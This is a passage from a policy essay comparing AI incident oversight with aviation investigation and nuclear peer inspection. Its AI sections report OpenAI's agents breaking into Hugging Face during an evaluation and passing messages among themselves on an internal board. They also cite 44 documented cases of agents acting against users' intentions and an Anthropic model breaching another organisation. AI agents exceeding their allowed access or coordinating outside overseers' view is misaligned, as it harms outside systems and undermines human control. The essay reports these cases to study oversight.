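These figures measure different things. People who have left the field may be less likely to answer a survey. Clay counted staff at frontier AI companies who work outside the safety teams. That count can include people in policy or operations, and it leaves out capabilities researchers at smaller companies. None of the figures accounts for safety staff whose work improves products, or for some people being far more productive than others. They also don't show the counterfactual effect, since some of these fellows would have joined an AI company anyway.

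Even if 9 per cent of fellows move into capabilities work, they are a tiny share of the companies' total hiring. Founders, early funding and influential methods therefore support the claim that safety field-building sped up AI development much better than fellows' jobs do.

### The case for working inside

Safety-minded staff might make up for some acceleration of AI development if they could change what their employers do. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thinks a frontier company can develop cheap safety measures for others to copy, try out policies that regulators could later require, and gather data on what advanced AI can do.

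In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explains why he chose to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model should behave. He thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world but is less sure than he would like. He would be willing to work there even if he thought otherwise, provided his own work did good. He also argues that people inside the companies can help slow AI down, for instance by sharing evidence of danger or getting their employer to support regulation. This is his reply to people who want a slowdown, who often say that the best place to work for one is outside the companies, since companies will resist it.

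He also acknowledges that Anthropic employs so many safety researchers that the field may become reluctant to criticize it, and that he is adding to the problem. He needs the company's approval to write publicly about his work there but not about AI in general, though informal pressure could still affect what he writes. Owning shares could make him less willing to support measures that would hurt sales. He plans to manage his finances so that he can afford to leave, and would treat losing the freedom to write as a strong reason to go. These precautions may protect his judgement, but they don't give him the power to stop a release.

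### The failed removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's non-profit board had formal control of the company, and its directors owed their duty to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman as chief executive. Five days later he was set to return, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

Several of those involved testified in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Ilya Sutskever, then a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board (RTÉ). His memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Another director, Helen Toner, said there was no single cause but a pattern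 that included resistance to the board's oversight. Tasha McCauley had "real doubts" about whether the directors could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he was not trying to deceive the board (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

The dispute exposed a weakness in the 2015 plan. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. If they were right, a board veto over dangerous releases would have been of little use, because directors can't block a release they don't know is dangerous.

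The directors could dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make anyone work for his successor. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. According to ABC7 News, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the court that the company had made contingency plans to hire Altman and other staff, but he denied demanding Altman's return. Employees also had money at stake, since a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

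Even people who cared most about safety signed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety, according to a court report reposted by Sarkariforms. Sutskever changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. Both could reasonably prefer that the researchers stay at OpenAI under Altman than work for a less careful owner, but their signatures helped to defeat the board. Toner and McCauley left the board, and Campbell worried that their replacements had less safety experience.

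The employees had shown that they could overrule the board within a week, though they used that power to keep the company together. Safety staff would have found it much harder to organise a similar threat over safety, because they were a minority and most of their colleagues stood to gain from the company's growth.

### Lost teams and silent leavers

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded another AI company, Safe Superintelligence.

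OpenAI broke up Campbell's AGI Readiness team late in 2024. Its members could look for other jobs in the company, but about half left. Campbell saw no opening for the work she wanted to do and resigned too. She told the court that OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without such work, though she thought that Musk's company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety.

A company that closes its safety team can continue the work by moving the staff to product teams, where they may influence the design more. But the company loses a leader who can object and a budget that outsiders can ask about, as OpenAI did.

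Former employees are among an AI company's best-informed critics. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it or disclose the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused even though he expected to lose about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman apologized and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company released former staff from the promise, though no law had forced it to. The public learned of the terms only because some people were willing to risk large sums.

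### What staff can do now

A group of employees can refuse to do particular work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. Refusal works best when the employees are hard to replace and the work is a small part of the business. Training frontier models is the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, so if a few researchers refuse to help, the companies will probably just replace or move them.

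Anyone can resign, and doing so attracts attention, but it also removes a critic from the company. When the leaders of a safety team leave, their colleagues lose protection, and those who remain may care less about safety. Leike's move to Anthropic gave a competitor a capable researcher, which may have been good for safety overall but did little to restrain OpenAI.

Staff can also speak publicly while keeping their jobs. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In March, Glass.ai had found 373 safety staff at four leading companies. Even if all 373 had signed, more than 700 of the signatures would have come from people in other jobs or at other companies, so concern about the pace of development extends beyond safety teams. Signing together also gives employees some protection, since a company can more easily punish one critic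 than several hundred. But an open letter is not binding, and signing one is much less risky than the threat to resign that brought Altman back.

An employee with evidence of a specific danger may do better to report it to an authority. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected certain employees of frontier AI developers who report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe the company is breaking the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the person who used it on the investigation.

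SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while working on a product may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking and so is of little help if the dangerous practice is legal. SB 53 also does not protect someone who goes straight to a newspaper.

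The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and if a whistleblower is treated badly after reporting, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason. The directive also protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. Like the California act, it is designed mainly for serious wrongdoing. Neither law gives AI researchers an outside body to which they can routinely and confidentially report small mistakes, including their own, as pilots in several countries can.

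## Aviation: learning from accidents and reported errors

Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have been able to report mistakes, including their own, to the space agency NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. These reports are one part of a process that governments and airlines built over several decades. Someone reports an accident or a near miss, an event that could have caused an accident but did not. Investigators with no power to punish anyone work out why it happened and recommend changes. The regulator and the airlines then decide whether to change their rules, equipment and training.

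### Investigators who cannot punish

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents. Congress created it in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation and made it independent in 1975. The department also contains the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and aircraft makers and runs air traffic control. An investigator in the same department would have found it awkward to blame the FAA for a crash.

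The NTSB can demand documents and testimony, and airlines must preserve the wreckage and flight recorders for it. It cannot fine an airline, ground an aircraft or change a rule, but it can make recommendations, and the FAA must answer each one in writing within 90 days. Federal law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. A mechanic who thinks an interview could lose him his licence, or an airline that thinks it could cost $100 million, has good reason to say as little as possible.

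The Board has only about 400 staff, so it asks the manufacturer, the airline and the unions to lend specialists who know the aircraft. Because these organizations have an interest in the result, the Board limits their influence by running the investigation itself, keeping their lawyers out and writing the analysis without them.

The NTSB's investigation of a car crash shows why it matters who writes the analysis. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) compares two accounts of the crash. Tesla's first statement stressed that drivers must stay attentive. The NTSB accepted that the driver had made mistakes, but also found that the car's design let people stop paying attention for long periods and that the system could not have recognised a lorry crossing its path. Dobbe draws on the safety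 engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that operators' errors result from the conditions they work in, so an investigation that considers only the operator's mistakes leaves those conditions in place for the next operator.

In *Moving Fast and Breaking Things*, Fiebig (2019) argues that flying became safe mainly because the authorities began to publish the causes of crashes and base compulsory rules on them. He dates the change to 1960, when two airliners collided over New York in much the same circumstances as two others had four years earlier. By 1989, he writes, two aircraft passing two miles apart could set off as thorough an inquiry as a collision had in 1960. He adds that airlines are under pressure to comply because the people who die in a crash are their own customers and because a regulator can ban a careless airline from its airports.

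### Reporting mistakes to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had taken the controller's clearance to approach as permission to descend at once, while they were still over high ground. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn TWA's.

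The FAA opened a reporting programme in May 1975 and promised not to punish most people who used it. Pilots were wary because the FAA could take away their licences. NASA had aviation experts but no power over anyone's career, so the FAA agreed to pay for the programme and let NASA run it. The NASA-run programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, opened in April 1976.

People who report a safety problem to NASA write their names on a detachable strip of the report form. NASA's analysts may phone them with questions before NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it. The analysts then remove anything else that could identify the sender, alert whoever can fix the hazard, and put many of the reports in a public database. FAA rules forbid the agency from using a report against the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime.

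The FAA may still learn of a mistake from another source, such as radar. In that case it can record a violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend her licence if she meets these conditions:

- She sent her report within ten days.
- She broke the rule by accident.
- The event involved no crime and no accident, and did not show that she was unfit to do her job.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

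This is an early example of what safety specialists call a just culture, in which people are not punished for honest mistakes but are still held accountable for recklessness and deliberate violations. A pilot who has strayed from her assigned altitude has a selfish reason to report it, and airlines learn about a mistake she would otherwise have kept to herself. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

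The reports reveal hazards but can't be used to measure how common they are. Reporting is voluntary, and someone who fears a penalty is more likely to report than someone who noticed a confusing chart. A rise in reports about one airport could mean that it has become more dangerous or that its pilots have become more willing to report.

### Teaching crews to speak up

In two accidents in the late 1970s, crew members noticed a possible danger but failed to make the captain act on it, a problem that new instruments would not have fixed. In March 1977 a KLM captain began his take-off in Tenerife without clearance, and his jumbo jet hit another on the runway, killing 583 people. His flight engineer had asked whether the other aircraft was clear of the runway, but the captain dismissed the question. In December 1978 a United captain circled near Portland, Oregon, dealing with a landing-gear problem,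 until the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. His crew knew the fuel was low but didn't warn him forcefully enough.

After the Portland crash, the NTSB recommended training captains to involve their crews in decisions and training other crew members to be assertive. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, United started a full course in 1981, and the FAA made the training, called crew resource management, compulsory for airlines in the 1990s. Captains learn to explain their plans and ask whether anyone has doubts. Junior officers learn to state a concern, propose an action and repeat it if the captain ignores them. Crews then practise together in a simulator.

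The best-known success came in 1989, when a United DC-10 lost all its hydraulic controls over Iowa. The captain, who had taken the training, let his crew and an off-duty instructor work out how to steer with the engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. He gave the training much of the credit. Research reviews have found that crews generally like the training and work together better in simulators after it. Nobody has shown convincingly that it reduces crashes, because crashes are rare and nearly every airline adopted the training, which left no untrained group for comparison.

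### The 83 per cent claim

In 1997 a White House commission called for an 80 per cent cut in the rate of fatal airline accidents within ten years. The FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions then formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Its analysts went through past accidents, listed measures that might have prevented each one, and ranked those measures by likely effect and practicality. Members voluntarily adopted the highest-ranked ones. Later, the team also began using flight data and staff reports to look for hazards that hadn't yet caused a crash.

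The FAA reports that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. Flying certainly became much safer, but the figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the team. Part of the fall would probably have happened anyway, since the team formed soon after an exceptionally bad year, in which two crashes alone killed 340 people. The FAA also measures the risk of death, which one large crash can raise sharply, whereas the commission's goal was fewer fatal accidents.

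Better technology also made flying safer. Systems that warn pilots of high ground ahead came into service in 1996, before the team existed, and in 2000 the FAA ordered airlines to install them. The team promoted these systems too, so it probably deserves some of the credit. Newer aircraft and engines also helped, and airlines in Western Europe became safer over the same period without belonging to the team. The team most likely helped airlines adopt good measures sooner than they otherwise would have, but there were too few crashes to calculate how much sooner.

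### Warnings without action

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB soon found that airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times in a little over three years. The FAA had the data but hadn't acted on the pattern.

The NTSB had also recommended for decades that aircraft carry equipment showing pilots where nearby aircraft are, according to The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*. Aircraft in busy airspace must broadcast their position, but the law didn't require them to receive other aircraft's broadcasts, and the helicopter was not transmitting that night. The Senate passed a safety bill in December 2025, the Board issued 50 recommendations on the crash the next month, and the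 House later passed a competing bill. In July the Board's head was still urging Congress to end a months-long standoff, Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*. On 17 November 2026 two leading senators announced an agreement to require the equipment on civilian aircraft, but lawmakers had yet to settle the rules for military ones.

Investigations of disasters often show that somebody knew of the danger and that the organisation had reasons not to act, though people tend to describe disasters as freak events. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the usual pattern. An investigator without the power to punish gets more candid answers but has to rely on others to act on its advice.

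### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty reading from one sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing had connected the software to only one of the two available sensors and left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

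A House of Representatives committee described in September 2020 how this had happened. Airbus had brought out a more efficient rival to the 737 in 2010, and Boeing hurried to respond with an update instead of a new design. The updated plane's main selling point was that existing 737 pilots wouldn't need simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the training turned out to be necessary. Any new system that pilots had to learn about therefore threatened both the price and the schedule. In 2013 Boeing employees discussed presenting MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, since calling it new might mean more certification work and training.

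The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing. Engineers on Boeing's payroll checked parts of the design on the FAA's behalf, and one of them agreed with the plan to play down MCAS. In a 2016 survey of these engineers, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful, but the FAA staff who decided on pilot training didn't know this when they let the company leave MCAS out of the manual. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing also argued to regulators that the system had worked well on a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways.

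The delegation weakened the check that was supposed to guard against commercial pressure. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would react in four seconds. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

The system for learning from accidents and reported errors also failed. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew on the same aircraft had the same fault and landed safely, but their written report left out important details and the aircraft flew again the next morning. After the crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the software,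 but the Ethiopian crash happened before Boeing finished the fix.

Delegation became dangerous when the manufacturer had a strong reason to hide something and its engineers had reason to fear their managers. Delegation alone does not explain the disaster, since the FAA had relied on manufacturers' staff for decades while flying grew steadily safer. The agency could hardly employ enough engineers to check everything itself.

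Congress responded in 2020 by passing a law that strengthened the FAA's control over these engineers and ordered an expert review of safety culture at companies that do delegated work. The review panel reported in February 2024, with 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other staff over safety culture, and found that some employees doubted the company's reporting channels would protect them. Boeing had changed how it managed the engineers who act for the FAA. This made interference harder, but managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings.

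A few weeks before the panel reported, part of the fuselage blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. Nobody died. The FAA limited production to 38 aircraft a month. In September 2025, nearly seven years after the first crash and 19 months after the panel criticised Boeing's safety culture, the FAA let Boeing resume the final sign-off of some individual aircraft. It raised the production limit to 42 a month in October. In November, a judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing at the Justice Department's request, after a settlement worth $1.1 billion.

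### Which AI incidents companies must report

AI companies had no comparable reporting duties until recently. The table shows the main rules for the most capable models.

| Rule | Applies from | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
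| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

No federal law imposes a similar duty. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report safety incidents and submit to outside review, and would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. In September, the bill's sponsor hoped for a November hearing.

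These laws set a high threshold for what counts as an incident. In California, stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control over a model count as critical safety incidents only if they lead to death or injury. The law does cover one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute each part of that definition at length.

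An incident in July 2026 tested these arrangements. During an evaluation of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody was hurt, so California's duty would depend on the clause about deception. The EU's rules mainly concern models that companies put on the European market, but about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model.

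Axios reported earlier warnings in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 26 June, agents had administrator access to an internal OpenAI system and were already leaving each other messages. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI paused a number of tests, closed the security gap and replaced the system, which also erased the messages. It approved a restart on 7 July, and the agents' main message board appeared the next day. An airline that had a serious incident would have to preserve the evidence until investigators released it.

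Companies do share some information voluntarily. Four of them gave METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, enough information for a May 2026 report to document 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Public databases of AI incidents are less useful for finding causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that they rely on volunteers and usually lack sensitive records such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The paper also notes that the EU's draft code asked for root-cause analysis without explaining how to do it.

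### Who investigated the attack

OpenAI led the investigation, and its own Safety and Security Committee oversaw it. According to its July 2026 statement on the incident, OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its account of what the agents did to its own and other companies' systems. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to study how the agents behaved. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood published a joint 91-page report.

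Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third is Redwood's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. A month earlier, METR had set out what a thorough investigation would need, so this one can be judged against METR's own standard.

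| What METR recommended | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | Only GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| A search for causes in the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
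| A judgement on the planned remedies | Outside the agreed scope |

The investigators were independent in some respects. They reached their own conclusions, tested whether OpenAI's data were complete and got more when they found gaps. Their first set had about 285 transcripts, and OpenAI later supplied a broader, partly overlapping set of 1,196. The investigators also published a long account of their own limitations.

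OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives these as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the period began on 26 June, though nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators say it redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text. They also admit that their need for good relations with AI companies and their worry about discouraging others from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and editing choices.

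The investigators had six days to analyze more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long. That was too much for people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators saw no sign that the analysis agents lied, but weren't confident they would have caught it.

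A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI for claiming credit for an independent investigation while setting such restrictive terms, and asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The comparison is fair on the most important points, since the NTSB decides what to examine, can compel evidence, and does not let the airline edit its findings. But the NTSB depends on the manufacturer's experts and typically takes a year or more to reach its conclusions. METR and Redwood published a detailed outside account in six weeks, even though no law required OpenAI to give anyone access.

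### What followed

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI announced that it would restrict network access during tests, isolate risky projects, alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and automatically pause work if nobody resolved it. It also paused some training. The planned remedies were outside the investigators' scope, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they would work.

In August 2026 Anthropic began collecting material on its own incidents for an outside investigation by METR, and found a batch of transcripts that its earlier search of about 141,000 had missed. According to SecurityWeek, the batch revealed a fourth case, previously unknown to the company, in which an early version of one of Anthropic's models had broken into another organisation's system in January.

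The terms of access then improved. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they saw only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have. They may publish assessments of risks and incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

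When METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gives the main conclusions and describes what is missing, but readers cannot check the reasoning. Aircraft makers have trade secrets too, and the NTSB can protect them, but the NTSB, not the manufacturer, makes the final decision about what to disclose.

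Two bills in Congress would create something closer to the NTSB for serious cyber incidents, including those involving AI. Senator Edward Markey's September 2026 bill proposes a five-member board that could subpoena evidence but not regulate, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The board would publish its findings and run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. As with the NTSB, the president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

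A Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed the second bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, on 18 November. Its board could not regulate, enforce rules or assign legal liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. It would sit inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend federal networks, so it might have to investigate failures by its own parent agency. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation to avoid that kind of conflict. Both bills' boards would deal mainly with cyber incidents, so neither would have a clear duty to investigate an AI system that caused harm in some other way.

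## Nuclear power: inspection by peers

The companies that run American nuclear power stations send experts into each other's plants about every two years to look for weaknesses that could cause an accident, whereas air accident investigators usually start work after something has gone wrong. The companies do this through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation in Atlanta that they founded in 1979 and still fund.

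### From Three Mile Island to INPO

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and turned off the emergency water supply. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time to prevent any damage. The manufacturer and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), knew about the mistake, but neither clearly warned the operators of similar reactors. On 28 March 1979 much the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the reactor was close to full power. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

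President Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported in October. It blamed people and organisations more than equipment, criticised the industry and the NRC, and told the companies to set and enforce their own standards of excellence. The companies founded INPO in December. Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it ever since, according to INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. INPO now has 22 members, about 375 staff (some on loan from the companies) and a budget of about $110 million, roughly a fifth of what the main philanthropic funders gave to AI safety in 2025.

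### What happens in an inspection

A full inspection team has 18 to 25 members, some from INPO and some from other companies' plants. Halfway between full inspections, INPO sends a smaller team, which can have as few as four members if the plant has a good record. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025. They share their experience with the plant and take anything it does better back to their own plants.

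The team studies the plant's data beforehand and watches staff at work, if possible during a refuelling shutdown, when the plant is busiest. It puts the operators through simulated emergencies and examines maintenance, engineering, fire protection, radiation protection and safety culture. NRC inspectors check whether a plant obeys federal rules, while INPO's teams compare it with standards that often go further. The INPO team records the plant's strengths and weaknesses, managers commit to specific improvements, and a later team checks whether these have worked.

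INPO also gives the plant an overall grade and reports it to the company's chief executive at a closing meeting. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) traces this practice to a 1983 workshop for chief executives, where each received indicators for his own plants. The grades run from 1, for excellent, to 5, for a plant whose safety margin is substantially reduced. Plants graded 3 or 4 may have leaders who set low standards, staff who don't know enough, or equipment problems in many areas. By 2007, no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade.

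INPO shares its grades with the industry's chief executives but not with the public. At the executives' annual meeting, INPO's president used to show everyone in the room each company's name and latest grade. An executive could dismiss a regulator's criticism as bureaucratic, but found it much harder to explain a poor grade to people who ran the same kind of plant.

INPO argues that staff would speak less frankly if outsiders could read its reports. A public-interest group sued the NRC for copies of some of them, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the agency could keep them secret. People who live near a badly graded plant therefore can't find out how it was graded. But if INPO discovers that a company hasn't reported something the law requires it to, INPO makes sure the NRC hears about it.

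The industry's insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also reads the reports, and the results affect companies' premiums. This gives INPO more power than its formal penalties alone would. If a member ignores it, INPO can complain to the chief executive, then to the board of directors, and finally suspend the company's membership. By 2007 it had never needed to suspend a member. A suspended company would have struggled to buy insurance, and the NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance for each site.

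INPO's work on training also has legal weight, because the NRC accepts accreditation of a plant's training programmes as a way to meet its own training rule. The NRC checks the accreditation process every year. An accrediting board that makes its own decisions reviews each plant's programmes every six years, and can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. INPO's Jeff Place told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, that the board's panels have five members, at least three of whom do not work for a nuclear utility.

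### Why the companies accepted it

The best-known explanation comes from the political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first detailed study of how nuclear safety changed after Three Mile Island. The main reason he gives is that a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so even a well-run company was vulnerable to the mistakes of the worst one. People in the industry say that "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere" (quoted in Verma and Williams, *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, 2025).

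The companies also share the cost of an accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owner of each large reactor must buy $500 million of private liability insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, whoever caused the accident. This raises the total available to about $16.3 billion. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe nearly $1.7 billion because of a mistake at another company's plant.

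But pooled liability can't have been the main reason for founding INPO. Congress created the pool in 1975, when each reactor's share was only $5 million, and it didn't prevent Three Mile Island. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after that accident, too little to draw on the pool. The companies had more to fear from the NRC, which could shut their plants, and from a public that no longer trusted them. The pool gave them a stronger reason to keep watching each other once Congress raised the contributions.

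INPO also relied on the NRC to force changes at companies that would not listen. It had criticized the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania for years, and knew about the plant's problems earlier and in more detail than the NRC did, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, changed little. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing letter about its management, and the chairman and president soon left.

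In 1979 most utilities were local monopolies, so a company lost no customers by teaching its neighbour to run a reactor better. INPO survived when utilities began to compete in the 1990s, partly because its members agreed not to share data about power markets through it.

Other industries have found the model harder to copy. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said such a body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* pointed out that oil companies were more numerous and varied than nuclear operators, had trade secrets to protect, and might break competition law by acting together. The industry set up a safety centre in 2011, but put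 it inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobby group. INPO, by contrast, refuses to promote nuclear power in public or in Congress because that would make its judgements less credible.

### Whether plants became safer

INPO reports that a typical plant in the early 1980s had six automatic emergency shutdowns (scrams) a year, and that by 2007 most plants had none. Workers' total radiation exposure and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. Plants also produced much more electricity. The table uses US Energy Information Administration data to show the average capacity factor, which is a plant's output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year.

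| Year | Average capacity factor of US nuclear plants |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 56% |
| 1985 | 58% |
| 1990 | 66% |
| 1995 | 77% |
| 2000 | 88% |
| 2010 | 91% |
| 2020 | 92% |

The timing makes it hard to give INPO all the credit. The average rose by 10 percentage points in INPO's first decade and by 22 in its second. New habits take years to spread, and in the early 1980s many plants had to shut down for changes the NRC demanded after Three Mile Island. But in the 1990s owners also closed some of their worst reactors and learned to refuel the others faster. Every American plant joined INPO at about the same time, so researchers have no uninspected plants to compare them with. Finnish and Swiss reactors were already running far more reliably than American ones in the 1980s, so American companies had plenty of known methods to adopt.

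Explanations of the improvement tend to stress different causes. In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's lobby group, credits the utilities, the NRC, INPO and the NRC's focus on the largest risks. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives more credit to protesters, who learned enough engineering to find faults in particular plants, and to the stricter rules and enforcement that followed the accident. INPO probably helped spread good practice faster than inspectors checking legal compliance could have, but nobody has measured how much faster.

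Capacity factor is also a poor measure of safety. A high capacity factor can mean that a plant rarely breaks down, which gives its operators fewer emergencies to handle, but it can also mean that the plant keeps running when it should shut down.

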